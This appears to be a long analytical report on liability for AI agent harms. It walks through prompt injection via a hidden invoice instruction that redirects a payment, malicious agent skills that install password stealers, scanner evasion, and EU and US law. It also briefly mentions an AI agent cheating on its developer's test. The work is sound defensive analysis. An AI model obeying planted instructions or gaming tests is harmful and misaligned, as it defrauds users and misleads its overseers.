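Somebody could have fixed each of the stdio vulnerabilities, but prompt injection, the attack in the accounting firm's invoice, is harder to eliminate. Training can teach a model to give an invoice less authority than its user, but the model receives the invoice and the user's instructions in one stream of text with no hard boundary between them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely.

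The case for upstream repair is still strong, because better training by the model provider helps every product that uses the model. But partial resistance doesn't go far against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a model obeys one planted instruction in 100, and each attempt is independent. A fraudster who sends 100 invoices has a 63% chance that at least one works:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If the provider halves the failure rate, the chance falls only to 39%. That is a real improvement, but the risk is still too high for most people to connect a bank account.

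A limit further downstream can work better. If the firm's bank login can pay only known suppliers, the payment is blocked whatever the model does. Only the firm knows who its suppliers are, so the argument from context is right in this case. The same limit does not protect the client's files, which need a backup or a restriction on deletion. The firm has to anticipate each kind of harm separately and is unlikely to think of them all.

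Windsurf's flaw combined both problems. Text from a website led the agent to edit its settings file, and the SDK then ran the command it found there. Better training might have made the agent refuse more often. A rule in the harness that stops the agent from editing that file without approval would work every time, provided the user can see what they are approving.

Suppliers can reasonably disclaim the parts they don't control. HashiCorp makes a plugin that connects agents to a store of passwords and keys, and its *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the inherent vulnerabilities of the underlying model, which HashiCorp can't retrain. But if the model provider also leaves responsibility for plugins to their authors, and the harness maker leaves responsibility for settings to the deployer, nobody examines the combination of parts that caused a loss.

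"Expected behaviour" is also a poor answer to prompt injection, because nobody intends a model to obey a fraudster. A better test is whether each party did what only it could do. The provider can train the model and publish how often it fails, and the plugin's author can label outside text as untrusted. The harness maker can require approval for payments and deletions, and the deployer can withhold access that the job doesn't need. In the accounting firm's case, at least three of the four fell short, and the firm could only limit the damage from the mislabelling.

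### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, turns part of this argument into law. It sets security requirements for software and hardware on the EU market. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but the Article 14 duty to report exploited flaws began on September 11, 2026 and covers products already on sale.

The main duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. From December 2027, a manufacturer will have to do the following.

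- **Check components.** Article 13(5) requires due diligence on third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that they don't compromise the product.
- **Repair and report upstream.** Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it and deal with the flaw in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer.
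- **Keep supporting the product.** Article 13(8) sets a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time than that. Security updates are normally free.
- **Ship safe defaults.** Annex I requires a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at release.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour that a supplier has documented. A company that sells a harness in the EU will therefore be unable to defend an exploitable product by arguing that the SDK works as designed. The company must send its fix to the SDK's maintainer, but Article 13(6) does not oblige the maintainer to accept it. The Act mostly supports Anthropic's position in its disagreement with OX, because it makes the seller of the finished product responsible, including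 Anthropic when it sells Claude Code.

Frequent releases complicate the support period. Article 13(10) lets a software manufacturer repair only its latest version, as long as users of older versions can upgrade free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their systems. Most harness makers will probably rely on this.

#### Reports within 24 and 72 hours

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security.

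A flaw is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it in a system without the owner's permission. OX's good-faith tests wouldn't count. The attacks on Artifactory in July happened before the duty began, and they might not have counted anyway, because it isn't obvious that an AI agent cheating on its developer's test is a "malicious actor".

#### Open-source stewards

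The Act's duties for manufacturers generally don't cover free software that nobody monetises. It places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that supports MCP would probably count as a steward. Article 24 requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. This article isn't among the provisions that started early. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act.

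These duties would not have forced the Linux Foundation to add OX's flag. It is reasonable to ask less of organisations that give their work away, but this means that the organisation that could most easily warn developers has the weakest obligation to do so.

#### Hosted models

The Act covers products and any remote data processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed under its responsibility. A model that a company rents out only as an online service is generally not a product under the Act. Other EU security rules may apply to that service, including the NIS2 Directive for cloud providers.

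If the same company sells a desktop harness that relies on its hosted model, the Act probably covers the model service as part of that product. The Act can therefore cover a model when a customer uses it through the provider's own program but not when the customer uses it through another company's program.

### The Act and the accounting firm's suppliers

Suppose the firm is in the EU and the theft took place after September 11, 2026. The harness is open-source, so much depends on whether its maker earns money from it, for instance by selling a paid edition or charging more for support than it costs to provide.

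| Party | Position under the Act | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Harness maker that earns money from the harness | Manufacturer | Report the exploited flaw and tell users now; check and repair inherited plugins from December 2027 |
| Foundation that supports the harness without selling it | Probably a steward | Keep a security policy and meet the lighter duties from December 2027 |
| Plugin's new maintainer, if an unpaid volunteer | Outside the Act | Nothing |
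| Registry operator | Not a manufacturer merely for hosting packages | Nothing for hosting alone |
| Model provider, renting its model to users of other companies' harnesses | Generally outside for that service | Nothing for that service |
| Accounting firm | User of the product | Nothing, as long as it doesn't market a modified version |

The 24 hours start when a commercial harness maker receives the firm's private report, if the report contains reliable evidence of the fraud. The harness maker would also have to tell affected users, so other businesses that open invoices with the same plugin would finally get a warning.

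From December 2027 the harness maker would have to correct the label itself, remove the plugin or find another effective remedy, without waiting for the plugin's maintainer to reply. It would have to offer the maintainer any fix it wrote. A default that lets an agent send $100,000 to a new account without anyone's approval would also be hard to call secure. But if volunteers wrote both the harness and the plugin and earned nothing from either, under the Act the firm would have no manufacturer to turn to and would have to repair the software itself or stop using it.

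## What is owed for an inherited or malicious plugin?

The accounting firm never chose the plugin that read its invoices. The plugin came with the harness, and a maintainer the firm had never heard of later took it over. A business can end up running a stranger's code in several ways, and who is best placed to notice a problem depends on how the code got there.

### Five ways to inherit a plugin

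The simplest way to inherit a plugin is to install a harness that already includes it. The harness maker selected the plugin and could have read its code, while the user may not know it is there. Other programs sometimes add themselves to a harness. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that Postman, a tool for testing software interfaces, added itself to Claude Code without asking.

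A plugin can also arrive as a dependency, which is a package installed automatically because another package needs it. Whoever wrote the other package could have checked the plugin. But dependencies have their own dependencies, and few people check more than one level down.

A fork is a copy of a project that someone develops separately. It doesn't get later fixes to the original unless its owner copies them across, so the owner has to watch the original for news of flaws. Forks also remain after the original is gone. In November 2026 the security firm AIR described fake "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills (plugins that consist mainly of written instructions), which worked like the real ones but also installed a password stealer. The attacker's account was gone by then, but Zahn reports that AIR still counted 413 forks. Only the site that hosts the copies can easily search them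 all.

When a plugin changes hands, its name and download page stay the same. The outgoing maintainer knows about the handover, and the registry can detect that a different account has started publishing. Users usually can't tell unless the maintainer or the registry tells them.

An update can make a harmless plugin harmful, and many programs install updates without asking. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a case on skills.sh, a directory that the company Vercel runs. Someone copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip, and the copies began collecting installs on July 5, 2026, while they were still clean. On July 11 the attacker added instructions that made agents steal passwords and keys. The skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day. By August 2 they had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but that figure includes repeat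 installs, and nobody knows how many people were affected.

Vercel held both the clean and the altered versions, so it could have compared them. It removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, which suggests it was willing to act but wasn't looking. The same attacker published two ordinary packages on PyPI, and outsiders spotted each within two hours.

### Event-stream, Log4Shell and xz

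Event-stream was a popular package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, gave it to a user called right9ctrl who had offered to maintain it. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that on September 9 the new maintainer added a malicious dependency. The code stole keys from Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, but only from accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. It did nothing on other developers' machines, so they had little reason to suspect it. Wayne writes that it was discovered only because it called an outdated function and somebody noticed.

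npm heard about it on November 26, eleven weeks after the change. It removed the bad versions and took over the package. Copay first said that it had released no affected builds, then confirmed that it had. Tarr had shared publishing rights before without trouble, and this person had seemed to be trying to help. What event-stream teaches is that a new publisher should count as a change to the software, even if the code is the same that day. The registry should announce it, and anyone who ships the package should review the next release as if it came from a new supplier.

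Log4Shell was an accidental flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record specially written text. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation in November 2021, and Apache's volunteers released a first fix about two weeks later. Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages in the main Java registry, about four-fifths of which had inherited Log4j through another dependency. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would stay in use for a decade or longer. Apache had done its part, but a company can't apply a fix if it doesn't know it has the component, so suppliers have to find out what they ship before an emergency.

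The xz backdoor took longer to prepare. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin had mentioned his mental health problems, and he gradually agreed. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden way into computers that used it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor a month later because logins on his test machine were taking half a second too long. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the release.

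A second person needed to check the xz releases, and the companies that built products on xz could have paid for that at very little cost to each. More suspicion from Collin would hardly have helped, because Jia Tan had done two years of real work.

### Bills of materials, provenance and exploitability statements

Suppliers increasingly publish records that address parts of these problems.

- A **software bill of materials** lists the components in a product, with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. A company with complete lists could have searched for Log4j in minutes.
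- **Signed provenance** records which source code a package came from and which system built it. The signature makes later tampering detectable.
- An **exploitability statement** gives a supplier's view of whether a known flaw affects its product. The usual answers are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. JFrog's list of upstream flaws that it considers harmless in Artifactory does a similar job.

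Provenance might have exposed event-stream's attacker, because the published dependency contained code missing from its public repository, as CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* describes. The xz release also differed from its public source. But a maintainer who puts malicious code in the public repository will still get a valid signature for it.

These records are much less informative about plugins written in plain language, as most skills largely are. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,453 skills, of which only about 10% included code files. A bill of materials for a skill without code files might list a single document. If that document contains an instruction to download a program from a website, the program is not in the package and probably won't be on the list. Attackers often rely on such downloads. Of 703 malicious skills in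 *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

An exploitability statement, in which a supplier states whether a known vulnerability affects its product, is harder to support when the vulnerability is an instruction written in plain text. A supplier can sometimes show that its product never runs a faulty function, but whether an agent follows an instruction depends on the model, the request and everything else the model has read. An accurate statement of "not affected" could become false after the next model update.

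Some plugins also change behavior without a new version. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a financial-advice skill that fetched its list of products from the publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations after the user installed the skill.

A fingerprint of the text is still useful. A harness that rejected any version without a reviewed fingerprint would have kept the July 11 instructions from reaching people who had installed the clean Paperclip copies.

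### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The same project runs ClawHub, a registry of skills for it. In early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill there by submitting one file, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

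Other counts from that winter vary widely. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an analysis that attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5, with 677 from one of them. *ClawdPwned*, another audit, judged 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) likely malicious, while Bitdefender put the share at around 17%. The auditors probably used different definitions of malicious, and counts that include removed skills will be higher than counts of only those still on the site. These figures support little more than the conclusion that a few publishers uploaded a lot of malware.

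#### How the registry and the project responded

Koi gave the registry its list so it could remove the skills, but removal alone didn't stop the attackers. On February 2 Snyk (2026), another security company, identified a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads. The skill was removed from ClawHub the next day, and its author published a renamed version later that day. Most of the plugin authors were attackers who could not be asked for a repair.

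ClawHub then added automatic checks by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. OpenClaw announced that it would approve skills with a clean result, put a warning on suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan all skills daily. It acknowledged that harmful instructions in plain language won't match a virus signature. The project also appointed a security adviser and promised a threat model, a code audit and a formal process for handling reports. These were sensible steps, but OpenClaw announced no new limit on what a skill could do once installed.

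Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked. Two delivered password stealers and used the same fake prerequisite as the skills in Koi's audit three months earlier. One of the two had a "Pass" from the registry's automated check. A third skill evaded the scanners with a simple trick and was still downloadable in mid-May, although JFrog had exposed it in March.

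The other two were scams, and a malware scanner would find little in either. The financial adviser sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other pooled money from many agents to push up the price of a cryptocurrency.

OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from its findings. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub.

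#### Would more scanners help?

In June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, examines a skill's instructions and the access it asks for. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared it with VirusTotal and a third scanner that searches for dangerous patterns in code and text. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one.

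SkillSpector flagged almost half of all the skills, but only 14 of the 206 that the ClawHub registry finally judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206, and no scanner flagged 50 of them. An AI model made nearly all of the final judgements, so these figures measure disagreement rather than accuracy. They still show that ClawHub could not rely on any single scanner to decide which skills to block. If it had blocked everything SkillSpector flagged, it would have lost almost half its catalogue and still let through 192 of the 206.

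Using several scanners is better, but it doesn't guarantee much either. When Zahn checked skills.sh on November 29, one of the fake "improved" skills was still there, and three scanners had passed it.

### What is fair to ask of each party

It is fair to expect an unpaid author to be honest about a plugin's condition. Someone who has lost interest should mark the plugin as unmaintained, and someone who hands it over to someone else should say so publicly, since either takes only a few minutes.

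Requiring an author to make repairs by a deadline, or for years, is a much larger demand. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr, writing as dominictarr (2018), explained that he had created the package for fun and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package." He proposed that people who depend on a package should either pay its maintainers or help with the work. This is fairer than a duty on the author because it puts the burden on those who benefit. Tarr defended the handover by saying that sharing publishing rights was common practice, which was reasonable in 2018. That defence is weaker for an author who does the same today, when closing the project is no more work than handing it over.

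Heavier duties could also drive volunteers away. An author who faces a repair deadline or a fine can delete the project, which leaves users with forks of uncertain quality, or give it to the first person who asks, which is how event-stream was compromised. EU law makes some allowance for this by placing lighter duties on open-source stewards and excluding free software from product liability when nobody supplies it commercially.

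But volunteers can meet some duties by doing less, so the objection doesn't apply to those. An author can close a project, a registry can stop publishing a trending list, and a harness maker with no time to review a dozen plugins can leave them out.

#### Registries that rank and scan

A registry that ranks plugins is recommending them, so it should be responsible for more than storing them. On ClawHub, attackers inflated download counts and ratings to place their skills above legitimate ones. A registry that displays such numbers should check them for manipulation and restart the count when a plugin changes owner or its content changes significantly. It should also show the change of owner on the plugin's page.

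Registries can't reasonably be expected to read every plugin by hand. Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)* noted that npm had almost a million packages and "negligible resources" for reviewing them. A registry can, however, hold back the riskiest submissions until a person has looked at them. Skills that send users elsewhere to install software would be an obvious place to start, because attackers use that method so often. Some honest skills also need other software, and their authors would have to wait a few days, but that seems a minor burden. The two password stealers that Unit 42 found in May are harder to excuse than the new kinds of fraud, because ClawHub had already seen hundreds of skills like them.

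A registry should also describe its scans accurately. "No known malware found" is a better label than "Pass", which a hurried user will take as approval. Removing a plugin from the site doesn't remove it from computers where it's already installed. After the event-stream incident, npm gave developers a command that checked whether they had the bad version. In ClawHub's case, Koi built a checking tool.

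#### Harnesses that install plugins by default

The harness maker owes the most for a plugin it installs by default, because it chose the plugin for the user. It should pin the plugin to a version that somebody has reviewed and check each update before passing it on, more carefully if the maintainer has changed.

It can also limit the damage from whatever it misses. *ClawdPwned* proposes that each plugin declare the permissions it needs in a manifest. If the harness enforces that list, an invoice-reading plugin that declared only file access can't send passwords to a website, however persuasive its instructions are.

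Volunteers who make harnesses may object that this is a lot of work. It is, but each plugin they leave out reduces it.

### The invoice plugin's two maintainers

Someone has to compare the plugin's versions from before and after the handover to find out who caused it to mislabel the accounting firm's invoice.

If the mislabelling was already there, the original author made an ordinary mistake that the new maintainer inherited, and the handover played no part in the theft. If it first appeared in the new maintainer's release, that is suspicious but doesn't prove malice, since people who take over unfamiliar code often break things. Signed provenance would help match each release to its source code, but it can't show what whoever wrote the code intended.

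Scanning would probably have missed the problem in either case, because the plugin contained no malware and the harmful instruction was in the invoice. A permission manifest wouldn't have stopped it either, because an invoice reader is supposed to read a file and hand the text to the model.

The original author owes little beyond an honest account of when the plugin was handed over and to whom. A new maintainer who made or inherited an innocent mistake but has no time to correct it should warn users and mark the plugin as abandoned. The registry should have displayed the handover. It should now block the faulty versions and give harness makers a way to check for them.

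The harness maker bears the most responsibility. In perhaps an hour, it could have put a harmless hidden instruction in a test invoice and checked the label the plugin attached. It should have repeated the test when a stranger began publishing the plugin's updates. If it had no time for these tests, it could have left the plugin out and let each user decide whether to install it.

Unit 42 advises organisations to audit a plugin's source files line by line, which an accounting firm can't do. The firm could have asked the harness maker for a bill of materials, which would have shown that the plugin was there and which version was running, but not that the label was wrong.

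## Does American product liability law reach the model, the harness and the plugin?

The accounting firm's client lost $100,000 and a set of personal files to software that the client never chose or used. American product liability law can help such people. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a company that sells a dangerously defective product is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the company took every possible care and had no contract with the victim. The Restatements are summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. They have no force until a state adopts them, but the vast majority of states have adopted section 402A, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

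### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) recognises three kinds of defect, and the victim has to prove something different for each.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The two poisoned versions of LiteLLM are an example from an agent stack, because the code people downloaded under LiteLLM's name was not the code its team had designed. Its team could reply that criminals made the change.

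A model's bad decision is harder to classify. A victim could argue that a model trained to put its user's instructions first departs from its design when it obeys instructions in an invoice. But every copy of the model has the same weakness, which suggests that the design is defective.

The distinction can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which concerned a truck whose rear axle came apart, the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The court added that in Texas, a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect. The victim has to identify a specific defect and rule out other causes. Even the company that trained a model may be unable to do that when the model fails.

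Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which the Third Restatement favours, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. States differ on whether the victim must prove an alternative design. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, notes that Minnesota does not require victims to prove that a feasible alternative existed. Gabison and Xian point out that comparing a design with its alternatives resembles asking whether the maker was careless, so strict liability for design is often less strict than the term suggests.

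A harness that sends money to a new account without human approval could have a design defect. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects victims to argue that an agent should have required such approval for high-stakes actions. An approval step is cheap, and many harnesses already have one. A victim who blames the model needs evidence that different training would have prevented the harm without making the model much less useful, which outsiders rarely have. Someone injured by Mythos 5 might have it, because Anthropic has admitted that it released the worse-behaved of two versions. Anthropic could answer that the released version was more usable, and a jury would then have to weigh that against its worse behavior.

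A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. For example, a harness maker might include an invoice reader without telling users that hidden text in an invoice can redirect a payment.

### Is software a product?

A victim can use these rules only if the agent, or the part that failed, is a product. Section 402A's examples are tangible things such as cars and chairs. Section 19 of the Third Restatement also starts from tangible goods but includes other items, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and someone harmed by a service normally has to prove carelessness.

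Gabison and Xian think agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. Oddly, this would make it harder for a victim to claim against an agent's maker when the user has less control over the agent.

The service argument is weakest for a harness or plugin that thousands of people install in identical form. It is stronger for a hosted model, which stays on the provider's servers. But even a hosted model has a lot in common with mass-produced goods, because every customer uses the same model and nobody at the provider exercises professional judgment over a particular customer's job.

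Another objection to treating a language model as a product is that it produces speech. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and they have rejected product liability claims in which plaintiffs blamed violence on Dungeons & Dragons or video games. But they distinguish between an idea and the thing that delivers it. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone. The claim was about a defect in the app, not the ideas in it.

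In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied that distinction to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss her claims. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

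On May 21, 2025, the court ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included chatbots programmed with human mannerisms and a failure to check users' ages. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects. The line between defects and expression will be hard to draw, because a chatbot's mannerisms consist largely of the words it produces.

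The court also said it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything, so a later court could still accept a better argument.

The speech objection seems weaker for an agent. A payment to a fraudster conveys no idea, and the client was harmed by the payment, not by reading something. The model provider's best reply is that its model produced only text and someone else's harness turned that text into a payment, but that is an argument about which supplier caused the harm rather than about speech.

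Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. In 2023 a federal court in California held that some functions of social media platforms could support product claims, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. The state litigation produced a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, which a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The verdict is poor evidence that an app is a product, because the state judge had allowed the plaintiffs to sue for negligence instead.

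None of these trial-court rulings binds other courts. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a tentative ruling in California, the judge declined to consider other material because a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value". The judge still allowed a product claim over Uber's app, since at that stage the plaintiffs needed only to allege that the app was a product.

### When a component's maker is liable

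Even if an agent is a product, its parts may come from companies that never saw the finished version. Section 5 of the Third Restatement, which The Florida Bar reprints with commentary, makes anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing components liable for harm to people or property in either of two situations.

1. The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
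2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The supplier of a sound part is otherwise protected. In a case that reached the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the trial court treated Fuji as the maker of a generator's engine but not of the generator, and found that it had no duty to warn the people who died. The law firm Thompson Coe published a lawyer's talk on section 5, *Component Suppliers*.

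Much depends on what counts as substantial participation. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and the official comment on this point, under which a supplier may participate substantially by designing a part specifically for the finished product, helping to change the product so that it can accept the part, or playing a large role in choosing the part. Building to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough by itself. California applies a similar rule, as Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* shows.

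#### What the court allowed against Google

Garcia alleged that Google was a component supplier because the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", where the founders had worked. She also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology and supplied the specialised processors that ran the model.

The court said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. Garcia alleged more than that, so the court let the claim proceed. It also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Garcia had alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models.

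On participation, the court relied heavily on the allegation that Character.AI could not have existed without Google's cloud services. It contrasted this with a 2006 case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a supplier can be indispensable to an app without taking part in its design. The power company is one example. If being indispensable were enough, every model provider would be a substantial participant in every agent that uses its model. The law professor Eric Goldman also criticizes the ruling, and suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the tragic facts and the unfamiliar technology flummoxed the judge.

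Google denied the allegations. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports a spokesperson's statement that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer called the ruling historic. The court held only that the alleged facts, if true, could make Google liable.

### Testing the model, the harness and the plugin

A victim could argue that a model that obeys hidden instructions in documents is defective in itself. The provider could reply that no model resists every such attack, so there is no reasonable alternative design. That reply would be weak if a competitor's model cost about the same and resisted far more of these attacks. The provider could also argue that a general-purpose model is like Fuji's engine, safe enough in many products and dangerous only in some.

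A provider that sells access to its model to anyone and publishes instructions probably doesn't participate substantially in the design of any one customer's agent. A provider that trains a special version for a harness maker, or helps design the harness's tools, might. If the provider sells its own harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, it is the maker of the finished product and section 5 does not protect it.

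A harness can be either a component or a finished product. If its maker sells it under its own name with a model and a set of plugins, the maker is liable for a defect anywhere in that package, including in a plugin someone else wrote. This holds even if the maker never read the plugin's code, because strict liability doesn't depend on care. If the deployer buys the harness and model separately, the harness is more like a component, but a missing approval step could still make the harness itself defective.

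The plugin is the easiest of the three to assess. An invoice reader that presents a stranger's words as trusted fails at its only task, so its maker could be liable for a defective component. It hardly matters whether the maker helped integrate the plugin into the agent, and most plugin makers don't know which agents use their work anyway.

Section 5 works badly when parts that are reasonable on their own are dangerous together. Suppose a plugin returns plain text, and its maker's documentation tells harness makers to treat that text as untrusted. Suppose also that a harness has an optional approval step, and its maker tells deployers to switch it on. A court might find neither part defective. If the accounting firm combined them itself, the victim would then have no product claim against anyone, because no supplier took part in the integration and the firm is not in the business of selling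 agents.

### Changes by the customer and warnings to the buyer

Section 402A applies only if a product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Suppliers can therefore defend themselves by blaming a later modification. This defence could protect the developer of a downloadable model that someone else had retrained to remove its refusals. It helps the provider of a hosted model less, because customers can change the model's instructions but usually not the model itself.

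A harness maker also has a weak defence if it blames a customer's change to ordinary settings. Customers are supposed to change those settings, and many courts reject the defence if the maker could have foreseen the change.

A plugin taken over by a new maintainer is a closer case. If the new maintainer's version arrived after the customer installed the harness, the harness maker could argue that a third party had substantially changed the product. The victim could answer that the harness was designed to install updates automatically, so it was working as sold.

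The sophisticated intermediary defence lets a supplier meet its duty to warn users by reasonably relying on its direct buyer to pass the warning on. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier must also either warn that buyer adequately or sell to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the danger.

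A model provider could use this defence if it warned a large harness maker about hidden instructions. It would have more trouble if its direct customer was a small accounting firm. Relying on buyers to handle a risk may also stop being reasonable once the supplier learns that they aren't doing so. After OX Security reported the same dangerous use of Anthropic's SDK in product after product, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that it could rely on developers to handle the risk. The defence doesn't apply to claims of defective design or manufacture.

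The court in *Garcia* noted that under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the product's warning label or already knew of the risk. A deployer that clicked through its harness's documentation without reading it may therefore lose such a claim.

### How Garcia ended, and what followed

In July 2025 the Florida court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms. No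 jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied any part of it.

Lawyers disagree about how significant the ruling is. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts now focus on how software is designed rather than whether to label it a product or a service. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* interprets it more narrowly because the case settled before a decision on the merits. The narrower interpretation is safer, although the ruling has clearly encouraged more suits.

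Courts made three relevant rulings in 2026.

- In February a California judge grouped a series of suits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), in the California Superior Court. The order was procedural, so the name doesn't mean that the court considers ChatGPT a product. There were twelve cases by May.
- In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that the ruling turned on how far the case overlapped with those in state court.
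- In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal (2026). This is a defamation case. It suggests that a company which avoids product liability by calling its output speech may still have to answer for what the output says.

The remaining sources report only arguments and allegations. Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has argued in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced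 suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought five more that week. In November, Google faced a product liability suit over its Gemini model on school laptops.

None of the three rulings decided whether a language model is a product, and none involved an agent that spent money or deleted files. Bills in Congress would define AI as a product, but none has become law.

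### Free software, business users and lost money

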